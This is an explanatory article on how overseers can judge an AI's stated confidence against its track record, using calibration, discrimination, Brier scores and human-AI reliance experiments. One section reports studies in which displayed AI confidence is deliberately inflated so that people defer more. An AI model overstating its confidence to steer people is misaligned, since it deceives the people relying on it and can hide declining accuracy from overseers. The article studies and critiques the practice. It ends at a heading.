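# Should overseers trust an AI's stated confidence, its track record, or neither?

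## What calibration, discrimination and a track record each measure

AI systems produce more answers, classifications and reports than people have time to check, so someone, the overseer, has to decide which to use. The overseer can accept an output, letting it stand unchecked, or escalate the case to a human reviewer. A person defers to the AI when they adopt its answer in place of their own judgment.

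An overseer deciding whether to rely on an AI's output has two guides that take little effort to consult: the AI's stated confidence and its track record. Stated confidence is the chance of being right that the AI reports, in words or as a number. A track record is the set of past outputs that somebody has checked for correctness, along with the share that were right. Much of the vocabulary for judging such numbers comes from weather forecasting, where people had to decide how far to rely on stated probabilities long before AI systems existed.

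Suppose an overseer has 1,000 AI answers and knows that 800 are right, but doesn't know which ones and has time to check only some of them. If the answers come from System A, every one has a stated confidence of 80%. If they come from System B, 600 have a stated confidence of 95%, and 594 of those are right. The other 400 have a stated confidence of 85%, and only 206 of those are right. System A's stated confidence exactly matches its success rate, while both of System B's figures are off, the 85% badly. Even so, System B is much more useful to an overseer who knows its history.

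### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. System A is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an overseer choose which answers to check because it gives them all the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the same example with a constant 70% in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

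Analysts usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. System A scores 0. System B has a gap of 4 points on 60% of its answers and 33.5 points on the other 40%, so its weighted average is 15.8 points.

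ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. Ten bins of equal width separate B's two confidence levels. Five bins put both levels between 80% and 100%, where the average confidence is 91% and the success rate is 80%, so B's ECE drops to 11 points although the system has not changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity as one of ECE's faults. They also note that always predicting a dataset's overall accuracy, as System A does, pushes ECE toward zero.

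Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) used how often OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true accuracy of 78%, but for particular kinds of case it ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is the degree to which an AI gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets won by someone who always bets that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. Ties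 count as half a win, as they also do in Prati and Johari's formula in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026).

With System A, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. With System B, there are 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs. In 115,236 of them (594 × 194), the right answer has a stated confidence of 95% and the wrong one 85%. Another 43,528 pairs tie, and in 1,236 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 137,000 / 160,000, or about 0.86.

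AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so subtracting 30 points from each of B's leaves it at 0.86. A model can therefore have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models from several families that, like B, separate right from wrong answers well but have a high ECE. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes System A's condition, an ECE of zero with an AUROC of 0.5, as a degenerate case. A low ECE, such as the 2.0% that Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) report in *GLiDE* for a model that chooses among fixed options, does not show on its own how well the model's confidence distinguishes errors from correct answers.

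AUROC also doesn't show how many right answers must be given up to reach a given accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the less confident answers meant withholding 52% of the right answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. System B has about the same AUROC as that second case and loses a similar share of right answers, but reaches a lower error rate because nearly all its errors sit in one group. An overseer who accepts only the answers it gives with 95% confidence accepts 60% of the total (the coverage), finds an error rate of 1% among them (the selective risk), and passes over 206 of the 800 right answers, or 26%. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to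 plot the whole curve of errors against lost answers, and to rely on neither ECE nor AUROC alone. An overseer would lose less than their simulation suggests, because a right answer escalated to a reviewer wastes the reviewer's time but isn't lost.

### The Brier score and Murphy's split

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score that responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

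$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) defines the original version, which adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. For System A, each right answer contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong answer 0.8² = 0.64, and the average is 0.160. System B scores 0.152, slightly better despite its miscalibration.

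The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 why the two land so close together. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, lightly adapted, his result is

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

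where $p_k$ is the confidence attached to group $k$, $o_k$ the success rate in that group and $\bar o$ the overall success rate. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so, confusingly, a large value is bad. Resolution is a credit for sorting answers into groups that really differ in how often they are right. It is the counterpart of discrimination, though it measures how far apart the groups are and AUROC looks only at their order. Uncertainty depends on nothing except the overall success rate, and at 80% it equals 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 for any system.

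System A has no reliability penalty and no resolution credit, so its score is the uncertainty term, 0.160. System B has a penalty of 0.046 and a credit of 0.054. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that stating the average rate every time also scores the uncertainty term, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Taken at face value, System B's figures meet that condition by less than 0.01.

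### What a record can repair

Suppose someone has already marked a large batch of B's earlier answers right or wrong, and the proportions match those above. The overseer can then replace "95%" with "99%" and "85%" with "51.5%". Call the result System C. This is recalibration, which uses a track record to map each confidence score to the success rate observed at that score. The reliability penalty falls to zero, the resolution credit doesn't change, and the Brier score falls to 0.106. Siegert shows that, in general, the reliability term equals the improvement in Brier score from relabelling every group with its observed rate.

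| System | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 95% on 600, 85% on 400 | 15.8 points | 0.86 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.152 |
| C | 99% on 600, 51.5% on 400 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.106 |

Relabelling would not help with System A, which gives every answer the same confidence. It would only replace one constant with another. In the answers marked so far, 80% were correct. Marking ten times as many old answers would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which answers to check. For that, an overseer needs a different confidence score, meaning any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. It might come from the model's internal probabilities, or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

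Recalibration is an old technique that takes little work. In a table of 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper, rain followed only about half of those at 80% or above, and he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He added that forecasts could match observed rates well and still not be useful, and that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another should just state the average rate. For neural networks, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities, was often the most effective repair as well as the simplest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recalibrated an AI's confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from score to success rate. They still could not pick out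 the AI's errors, because right and wrong answers had much the same spread of confidence, which is a milder form of System A's problem.

A repair of this kind is only as reliable as the record it uses. Siegert warns that relabelling by observed rates goes wrong when there are nearly as many distinct confidence values as cases. If a score of 83.7% has occurred only twice, its observed rate must be 0%, 50% or 100%, and two cases are too few to make any of those a reliable estimate. The old cases also have to resemble the new ones. If next month's questions are harder, a corrected confidence of 99% will still reflect accuracy on last month's easier questions.

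Researchers disagree about which property to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result and consider AUROC less useful for deployment, while Yona and colleagues put discrimination first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue from two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors with low confidence. They attribute the difference to calibration, but it must be discrimination, because their own example of the constant 70% shows that a perfectly calibrated model may flag nothing. Their concern about calibration does apply to a person who has no record to check an AI's number against and has to take it at face value. An overseer who has a record can use it to calibrate the scores afterwards, but can't use it to add discrimination that the scores lack.

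### When to accept an answer

How sure is sure enough depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI's answer is right, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the chance that the reviewer gets the case right. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of $(1-q)L$. Escalating it costs $c$ for certain, plus $(1-r)L$ for the errors that survive review. Accepting is at least as good when

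$$(1-q)L\le c+(1-r)L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q\ge r-\frac{c}{L}$$

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same rule for fields read off invoices and bank statements, with the reviewer's error rate in place of $r$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the special case of a reviewer who never errs, where the threshold becomes $1-c/L$. The cost of a review is often measurable. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly pay.

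If an error costs 100, a review costs 20, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold for accepting an answer is 0.95 − 0.20 = 75%. With System A, the overseer accepts everything, and the 200 errors cost 20,000. (Escalating everything would cost 25,000.) Taking System B's confidence at face value leads to the same result, because 95% and 85% are both above the threshold. With System C, the overseer accepts the 600 answers at 99% and escalates the 400 at 51.5%, for a total cost of 10,600. B and C rank the answers identically, so the saving of almost half comes from correcting the labels.

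If a review costs 5 instead, the threshold rises to 90%. B's raw numbers happen to fall on the correct sides of it, so B and C lead to identical decisions. Miscalibration does harm when it moves a case across the threshold. When confidence takes many values, some cases will usually lie near the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost increases with the size of a constant bias.

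Comparing $q$ with a threshold computed from $r$, $c$ and $L$ requires calibration, meaning that answers given with 85% confidence are right 85% of the time. Without discrimination, the rule produces the same decision for every case in the batch. The AI's confidence doesn't provide $r$, $c$ or $L$, which depend on the reviewer and the stakes. As $L$ grows, $c/L$ shrinks toward zero and the threshold rises toward $r$. When the loss from an error is very large, accepting an answer unchecked therefore makes sense only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as the reviewer.

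An AI's confidence also has to be calibrated for whatever the overseer is accepting. Lonkar observes that confidence in single words or fields does not carry over to a whole document. If each of the 20 fields in an invoice has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 82%.

So far $r$ has been one number, but real reviewers find some cases harder than others. Suppose the reviewer is right on 99% of the cases in C's confident group and 50% of those in the doubtful group. Then the doubtful cases should stay with the AI even if review is free, because the AI is right on 51.5% of them. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result for a model that can hand a case to a second model. The best rule is to hand a case over when the second model's chance of being right on it exceeds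 the first's by more than the cost of handing it over. The first model's confidence is enough by itself if the second model's error rate is constant across cases. It can mislead when the second model is a specialist, good on some cases and poor on others, or when the cases are so noisy that no model does better than chance. The same mathematics applies when the second judge is a person, so an AI's low confidence is a reason to escalate only where a person would do better.

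### What a success rate proves

An overseer who has only a success rate is in the same position as someone using System A. The rate supplies one value of $q$ for every case, so the rule returns the same decision for all of them. This can be enough. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time on cases of this kind and the threshold is 95%, accepting every answer is better than escalating them all, and the overseer can tell this without confidence numbers. But the rate contains no information specific to the case at hand. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a model to predict which mathematics problems it could solve. It predicted that it would solve 82.4% of them, very close to the 81.8% it actually solved, but only 79.0% of its individual predictions were correct.

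A success rate can also look impressive because it counts easy successes that nobody cares about. In *The Finley Affair* (1996), Murphy recounts how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. That figure included forecasts of "no tornado". Because tornadoes are rare, someone who never predicted one would also have been right nearly every time.

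Then there is the question of how much a record can prove when it contains no failures. Let the true failure rate be $p$. The chance of getting through $n$ independent cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has sunk to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record less likely than that:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

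The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A hundred cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and three hundred such cases with a rate as high as 1%. Under Lonkar's exact version of the formula, it takes about 2,995 such cases to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000.

Independence is a demanding requirement here. Lonkar's example is a stack of invoices printed from one supplier's template. If the software reads that template correctly once, it will probably do so every time, so a thousand such invoices may provide little more evidence about other suppliers than one would. The count also has to come from the group of cases that the overseer means to accept. System C's confident group contains 600 answers with 6 failures. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of nearly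 2% on its failure rate, so the "99%" on its label might be 98%. If all 600 answers had been right, the bound would still be 0.5%, five times the failure rate allowed by an overseer whose costs put the acceptance threshold at 99.9%.

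## Experiments that show people a confidence number

The rule for accepting an answer assumes that the overseer reads a confidence of 85% as an 85% chance of being right, and acts on it. Several research groups have tested what people do with such a number. In most of their experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and its confidence, and then either keeps the first answer or defers to the AI. Participants can over-rely on the AI by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Researchers hope for complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

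### Trust that follows confidence without better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 online workers saw eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more, earning five cents for each right answer and losing two for each wrong one. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it is right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction or had to decide whether to use it without seeing it, and whether the AI had access to marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This gave eight conditions with nine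 people in each.

Participants who saw no confidence number switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the number switched far more often when it was above 80%, even when they could not see the prediction itself. So people used the number roughly as intended, but their final accuracy was no better than that of participants who never saw it.

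Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to people and the AI making mistakes on the same cases. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, people fell back on their own judgment, which was no better. When it was high, most people had already reached the same answer, so deferring to the AI changed little. Zhang and colleagues withheld marital status from the model to give people an advantage, but this only lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases from 84% to 83% and did little to change the pattern. The main comparison had 36 people on each side, so the experiment could also have missed a gain of two or three percentage points.

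### Labels that separate right answers from wrong ones

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. In the study, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. The "AI" was a script that correctly answered 10 of the 20 puzzles and labeled each answer high, medium or low confidence.

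On eight puzzles the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. On seven the label was reversed, so the script was either overconfident (wrong, with high confidence) or underconfident (right, with low confidence). The other five had medium confidence. Every participant saw all 20 puzzles, mixed together, and nobody told them which labels to believe.

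When the label suited the advice, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first answer and the final one (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). When the label was backwards, accuracy rose by 2 points, and the interval included zero. Backwards labels increased both under-reliance and over-reliance. Fregosi and colleagues measured under-reliance among people whose first answer was wrong and whose advice was right, using an odds ratio that is above 1 when people kept the wrong answer more often than they took the advice. The ratio was 0.54 with suitable labels and 6.29 with backwards ones, so a low-confidence label was enough to make most people reject a correct answer. The matching ratio for over-reliance, among people who started out right and received wrong advice, rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Since 0.46 is still below 1, most of these people kept their right answer even when the wrong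 advice was labelled as confident.

Fregosi and colleagues call the suitable labels "calibrated", but they varied discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is 1 on the eight puzzles with suitable labels and 0 on the seven with backwards ones. The experiment therefore shows how much people gain when confidence ranks the answers perfectly and how little they gain when the ranking is reversed. It doesn't show what happens when a system's numbers are all somewhat too high.

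This helps explain why the result differs so much from the one from 2020. Zhang and colleagues compared a confidence number with no number. Fregosi and colleagues compared good labels with bad ones and had no condition without labels, so part of the 18-point difference is harm from the bad labels. Their good labels also separated right advice from wrong far better than Zhang and colleagues' confidence numbers did. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, and a calibrated model with that spread has an AUROC of only about 0.71. The puzzles also left much more room for improvement, because people's first answers were wrong about three times in four and right advice could often correct them. The people guessing incomes in the 2020 study already agreed with the AI on most of the cases it was sure about.

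The design also has a weakness, because everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and the same label on each. If people were already more willing to change their minds on the puzzles that had suitable labels, that would explain some of the gap. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend random ordering in future studies.

### Miscalibration that people don't notice

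*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on the effect of calibration itself. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people get right about 65% of the time without help. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Each group had 42 people. Participants judged 10 practice photographs, answered a survey about the AI, then judged 30 more. In the first experiment, they never learned whether any answer was right.

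The survey asked whether the AI had been underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Among people with the underconfident AI, 29% chose correctly, compared with 26% of those with the overconfident AI. Random guessing would have scored 33%. Most people thought the confidence numbers were accurate, and they trusted all three versions of the AI about equally. They probably could not have done better, since ten photographs without answers contain almost no information about calibration.

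In a second experiment with 126 new participants, Li and colleagues told people which kind of AI they had. They also gave the right answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. This time, about three-quarters of the participants recognised the miscalibration. The table shows what each group did with the 30 main photographs, for which no one received feedback.

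| AI's average confidence (always 70% right) | Told about calibration, with feedback in practice | Switched to wrong advice | Failed to switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

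Without the warning about overconfidence, people gained at least 40% less from confidence numbers that were ten points too high or too low than from calibrated ones. They accepted more wrong answers when the numbers were too high and passed up more right ones when the numbers were too low. The warning cut the rate of switching to wrong advice from 41% to 32%, but people also became more likely to pass up right advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. The difference between gains of 7.2 and 8.0 points is well within chance.

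Li and colleagues told participants using the underconfident AI that it was right more often than its confidence numbers indicated, which is a reason to follow it more. Yet these participants followed it about as often as before, and on the survey they reported less trust in its predictions than participants who had received no warning. They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the AI was less reliable in general.

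An overseer with a track record would add ten points to each number, or subtract ten. Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, but left them to correct the numbers themselves. The warning about overconfidence gave the example of a system that claims 90% and achieves 70%. That gap is twice the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have overcorrected. The experiment is good evidence against displaying uncorrected numbers with a disclaimer, but much weaker evidence against correcting the numbers before anyone sees them. The groups with calibrated confidence did best in both experiments. If they started from about 65%, a gain of 12 points took them to about 77%, ahead of the AI's 70%. That would be complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, which Zhang and colleagues had looked for and not found.

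### Overstating confidence on purpose

Calibrated numbers help only if people give them the right weight, and there is evidence that they don't. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, start from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In that theory people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

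$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Nizri and colleagues adopted an earlier estimate for Americans, $\gamma=0.71$, at which people give a stated 90% the weight of about 79% and a stated 10% the weight of about 17%. They ran the function backwards to find which number to display so that people would act on the true one. In tasks about cancelling an outdoor event because of rain and about approving loans, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the forecasts were calibrated and then stretched this way, but not when they were only calibrated. Reported trust stayed the same throughout. The study measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, which is not the same as how good the decisions were.

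Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did measure accuracy. Their participants answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. The "AI" advice was in fact the averaged answers of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated. Even so, people changed their response in only about half the cases after seeing it. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to choose a new scale for the displayed confidence:

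$$\text{displayed confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha a+\beta)}},\qquad a=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. Raising $\beta$ to 1 turns 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%, and no displayed confidence is below 73%. The recommended answer and the order of the confidence levels stay the same, so only calibration gets worse.

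People who saw the inflated numbers were generally more accurate in the end than people who saw the uninflated ones. In a repeat with British participants, they were more accurate by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. These results appear to contradict Li and colleagues, who also used photographs of American cities and found that overstated confidence did harm.

The two results are consistent once we account for the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI. Inflated confidence makes people defer more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Whether this helps depends on who is usually right when they disagree. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided people 64%. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people defer more would help. For an AI that is right 70% of the time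 and a person who is right 65% of the time, the same calculation on a two-choice question gives 56%, so deferring more without regard to which cases are doubtful would gain very little. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate.

But where the gap is that wide, an overseer could simply accept the advice every time. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' first round of data, people who saw honest advice on the paintings reached 75.5% accuracy. Another 8.5 points would bring them to 84%, still short of the 90% they would have reached by always accepting the advice.

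Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and did not study how people adapt, so their work leaves open whether the benefit would last. They also say that they don't propose the method for practical use. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised 2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, calculated how adaptation would change the effect of exaggerated confidence, using data from a large experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. If people kept reacting to displayed numbers as they react to honest ones, the designer's best policy would be to show 100% for every statement with at least a 75% chance of being true and 0% for every statement with a chance of 32% or less. Expected accuracy would then be 74.7%, against 73.5% for honest display. Once people have learned what the displayed numbers mean, it falls to 73.3%, slightly below honest display,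 because they can't tell a statement with a 76% chance of being true from one with a 99% chance. Vodrahalli and colleagues' gentler curve preserves the order of the numbers, so a person who learned the curve could recover the original numbers, but the benefit of the adjustment would then disappear.

Whether people learn to reinterpret miscalibrated confidence depends on whether they find out who was right. *Learning to Trust*, a 2026 study, examines how well they do this when feedback is immediate.

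Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) saw only the AI's confidence, guessed whether its answer was right, and immediately learned whether it was. Feedback can also make people stop trusting an exaggerating system altogether. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that confidently wrong answers lowered users' trust, while right answers given with low confidence affected it much less. Without feedback, exaggeration could work indefinitely. In four experiments on repeated conversations, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they learned the correct answers. Otherwise, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. So the benefit of overstated confidence is most likely to last where nobody checks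 the outcomes, which is also where nobody would notice if the AI became less accurate and the exaggeration began to do harm.

### Overrating one's own judgment, and trying less

The experiment behind Agarwal and colleagues' calculation also shows why people make poor use of a confidence number even when it is well calibrated. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Beside each statement, they saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the chance that it was true. The researchers had recalibrated these estimates against known answers. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer after every statement.

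In one experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence number were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the gap between them was large in some cases. When the AI's number was 50%, which gave people no help, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested several arrangements on 2,000 other people. People were right 68.9% of the time without the AI's confidence figure and 72.3% with it. Replacing the exact percentage with one of three values did as well, at 72.5%. Accuracy reached 74.9% when the AI's answer was accepted wherever its figure was decisive and the remaining cases went to people who saw the figure. Hiding the figure from those people lowered accuracy only to 74.7%. Nearly all the benefit of the AI's confidence therefore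 came from using it to decide which cases people should see.

Why did people overrule a confident AI too often? They may have thought too little of the AI or too much of themselves. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues used the people who saw no AI figure to estimate how good participants' own evidence was. They could then compare the way people combined that evidence with the AI's figure against the best possible way. In a simple version of their model, with $s$ for the chance of truth on the person's own evidence, $x$ for the AI's figure and $p$ for the person's final estimate, the fitted weights were

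$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.6\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}+0.8\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a person's own evidence gives a statement a 35% chance of being true and the AI's stated confidence is 70%. With both weights at 1, the combined chance is 56%, so the person should call the statement true. With the fitted weights, it is 42%, so the person calls it false.

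People lost accuracy mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Perfect weighting would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting this overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI alone by only 0.1. The raw answers also show overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues had not planned the weighting analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

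This result may not carry over to professionals. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues, radiologists gave their own readings about the right weight (0.87) but largely ignored the AI (0.26). If this difference holds generally, amateurs most need feedback on their own mistakes, while experts need evidence of how often the AI is right.

Reduced effort was a separate, smaller problem. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%. Compared with seeing no figure, seeing one reduced search-link clicks, outside sources consulted and time spent by around a tenth each. The quality of people's own evidence hardly suffered. The chance that it pointed to the right answer fell by 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as probably false. Many of these participants looked less carefully at cases where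 the AI was confident, which would be sensible if they were going to defer to it, but then overruled it.

This matters more as AI systems improve. In the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's confidence figures with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and predicted the results from how people responded in 2024. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. Showing people its confidence figures and leaving every decision to them would lower accuracy to 83.0%. Accepting Sol's confident answers and escalating the other 13.9% would give 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points higher than accepting all its answers. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a stated confidence of 95% the same way for both models, which no one has yet tested.

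## Experiments that set stated confidence against observed accuracy

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a confidence number but had little or no record of the system's accuracy to check it against. An overseer who has used a system for months has both, and the two can conflict, for example if a model reports 60% confidence in an answer after getting 19 of the last 20 right. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested which of the two people follow when they have both.

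### Confidence against a record of 20 predictions

The 1,224 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. Each profile gave both people's basic details, what the first person valued in a partner and how they had rated the other. In each task, the participant made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and its confidence, made a final prediction, and then estimated the chance that the model was right. After 20 tasks (Phase 1), participants learned how many predictions they and the model had each got right, but not which ones. They then did another 20 tasks (Phase 2) without further feedback.

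Rechkemmer and Yin varied three things at two levels each, in a 2×2×2 design. The model's confidence was either between 50% and 80% on every task or between 80% and 100% on every task. Its stated accuracy, which the instructions described as its success rate on a large earlier data set, was 60% or 90%. Its observed accuracy in Phase 1 was 55% (11 of 20) or 95% (19 of 20). In Phase 2, all eight groups saw the same 20 predictions, of which 16 were right, so only the model's confidence and accuracy figures could make the groups behave differently.

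The table shows how much each number mattered in Phase 2. The effects are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What was higher | Belief that the model was right | Final agreement with the model | Switching after a disagreement | Trust reported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | none found | none found | none found |
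| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be zero) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence changed what people believed about the model's accuracy without changing how often they followed it. This was also true in Phase 1, before anyone had seen a record. Among people whose model was doing badly, higher confidence raised their estimates of its accuracy by 7.2 percentage points but had no reliable effect on switching. Raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% changed their estimates by only 2.7 points but made them switch 5.5 points more often. In Phase 2, a high stated accuracy made people switch more only if the observed accuracy was also high.

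Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate. They also suspect that participants partly copied the model's number, because they saw it just before being asked for their own on the same 0-to-1 scale. A third possibility is that people switch only when their belief in the model passes some threshold, and that a few extra points of belief were seldom enough to pass it.

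The experiment provides little evidence about discrimination, because each participant saw only low confidence numbers or only high ones. It compares a model that is generally unsure with one that is generally sure. Zhang and colleagues, whose income-guessing participants each saw the full range from 50% to 100%, found that people switched more often on the high numbers. People may well use confidence to tell one answer from another while ignoring its general level, which would be reasonable when they have a track record that is a better guide to the model's overall accuracy. Using confidence that way would also have helped less in this experiment than it might have, because only one of the four models behind it had confidence that clearly correlated with being right across the 40 tasks.

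### What 20 predictions can prove

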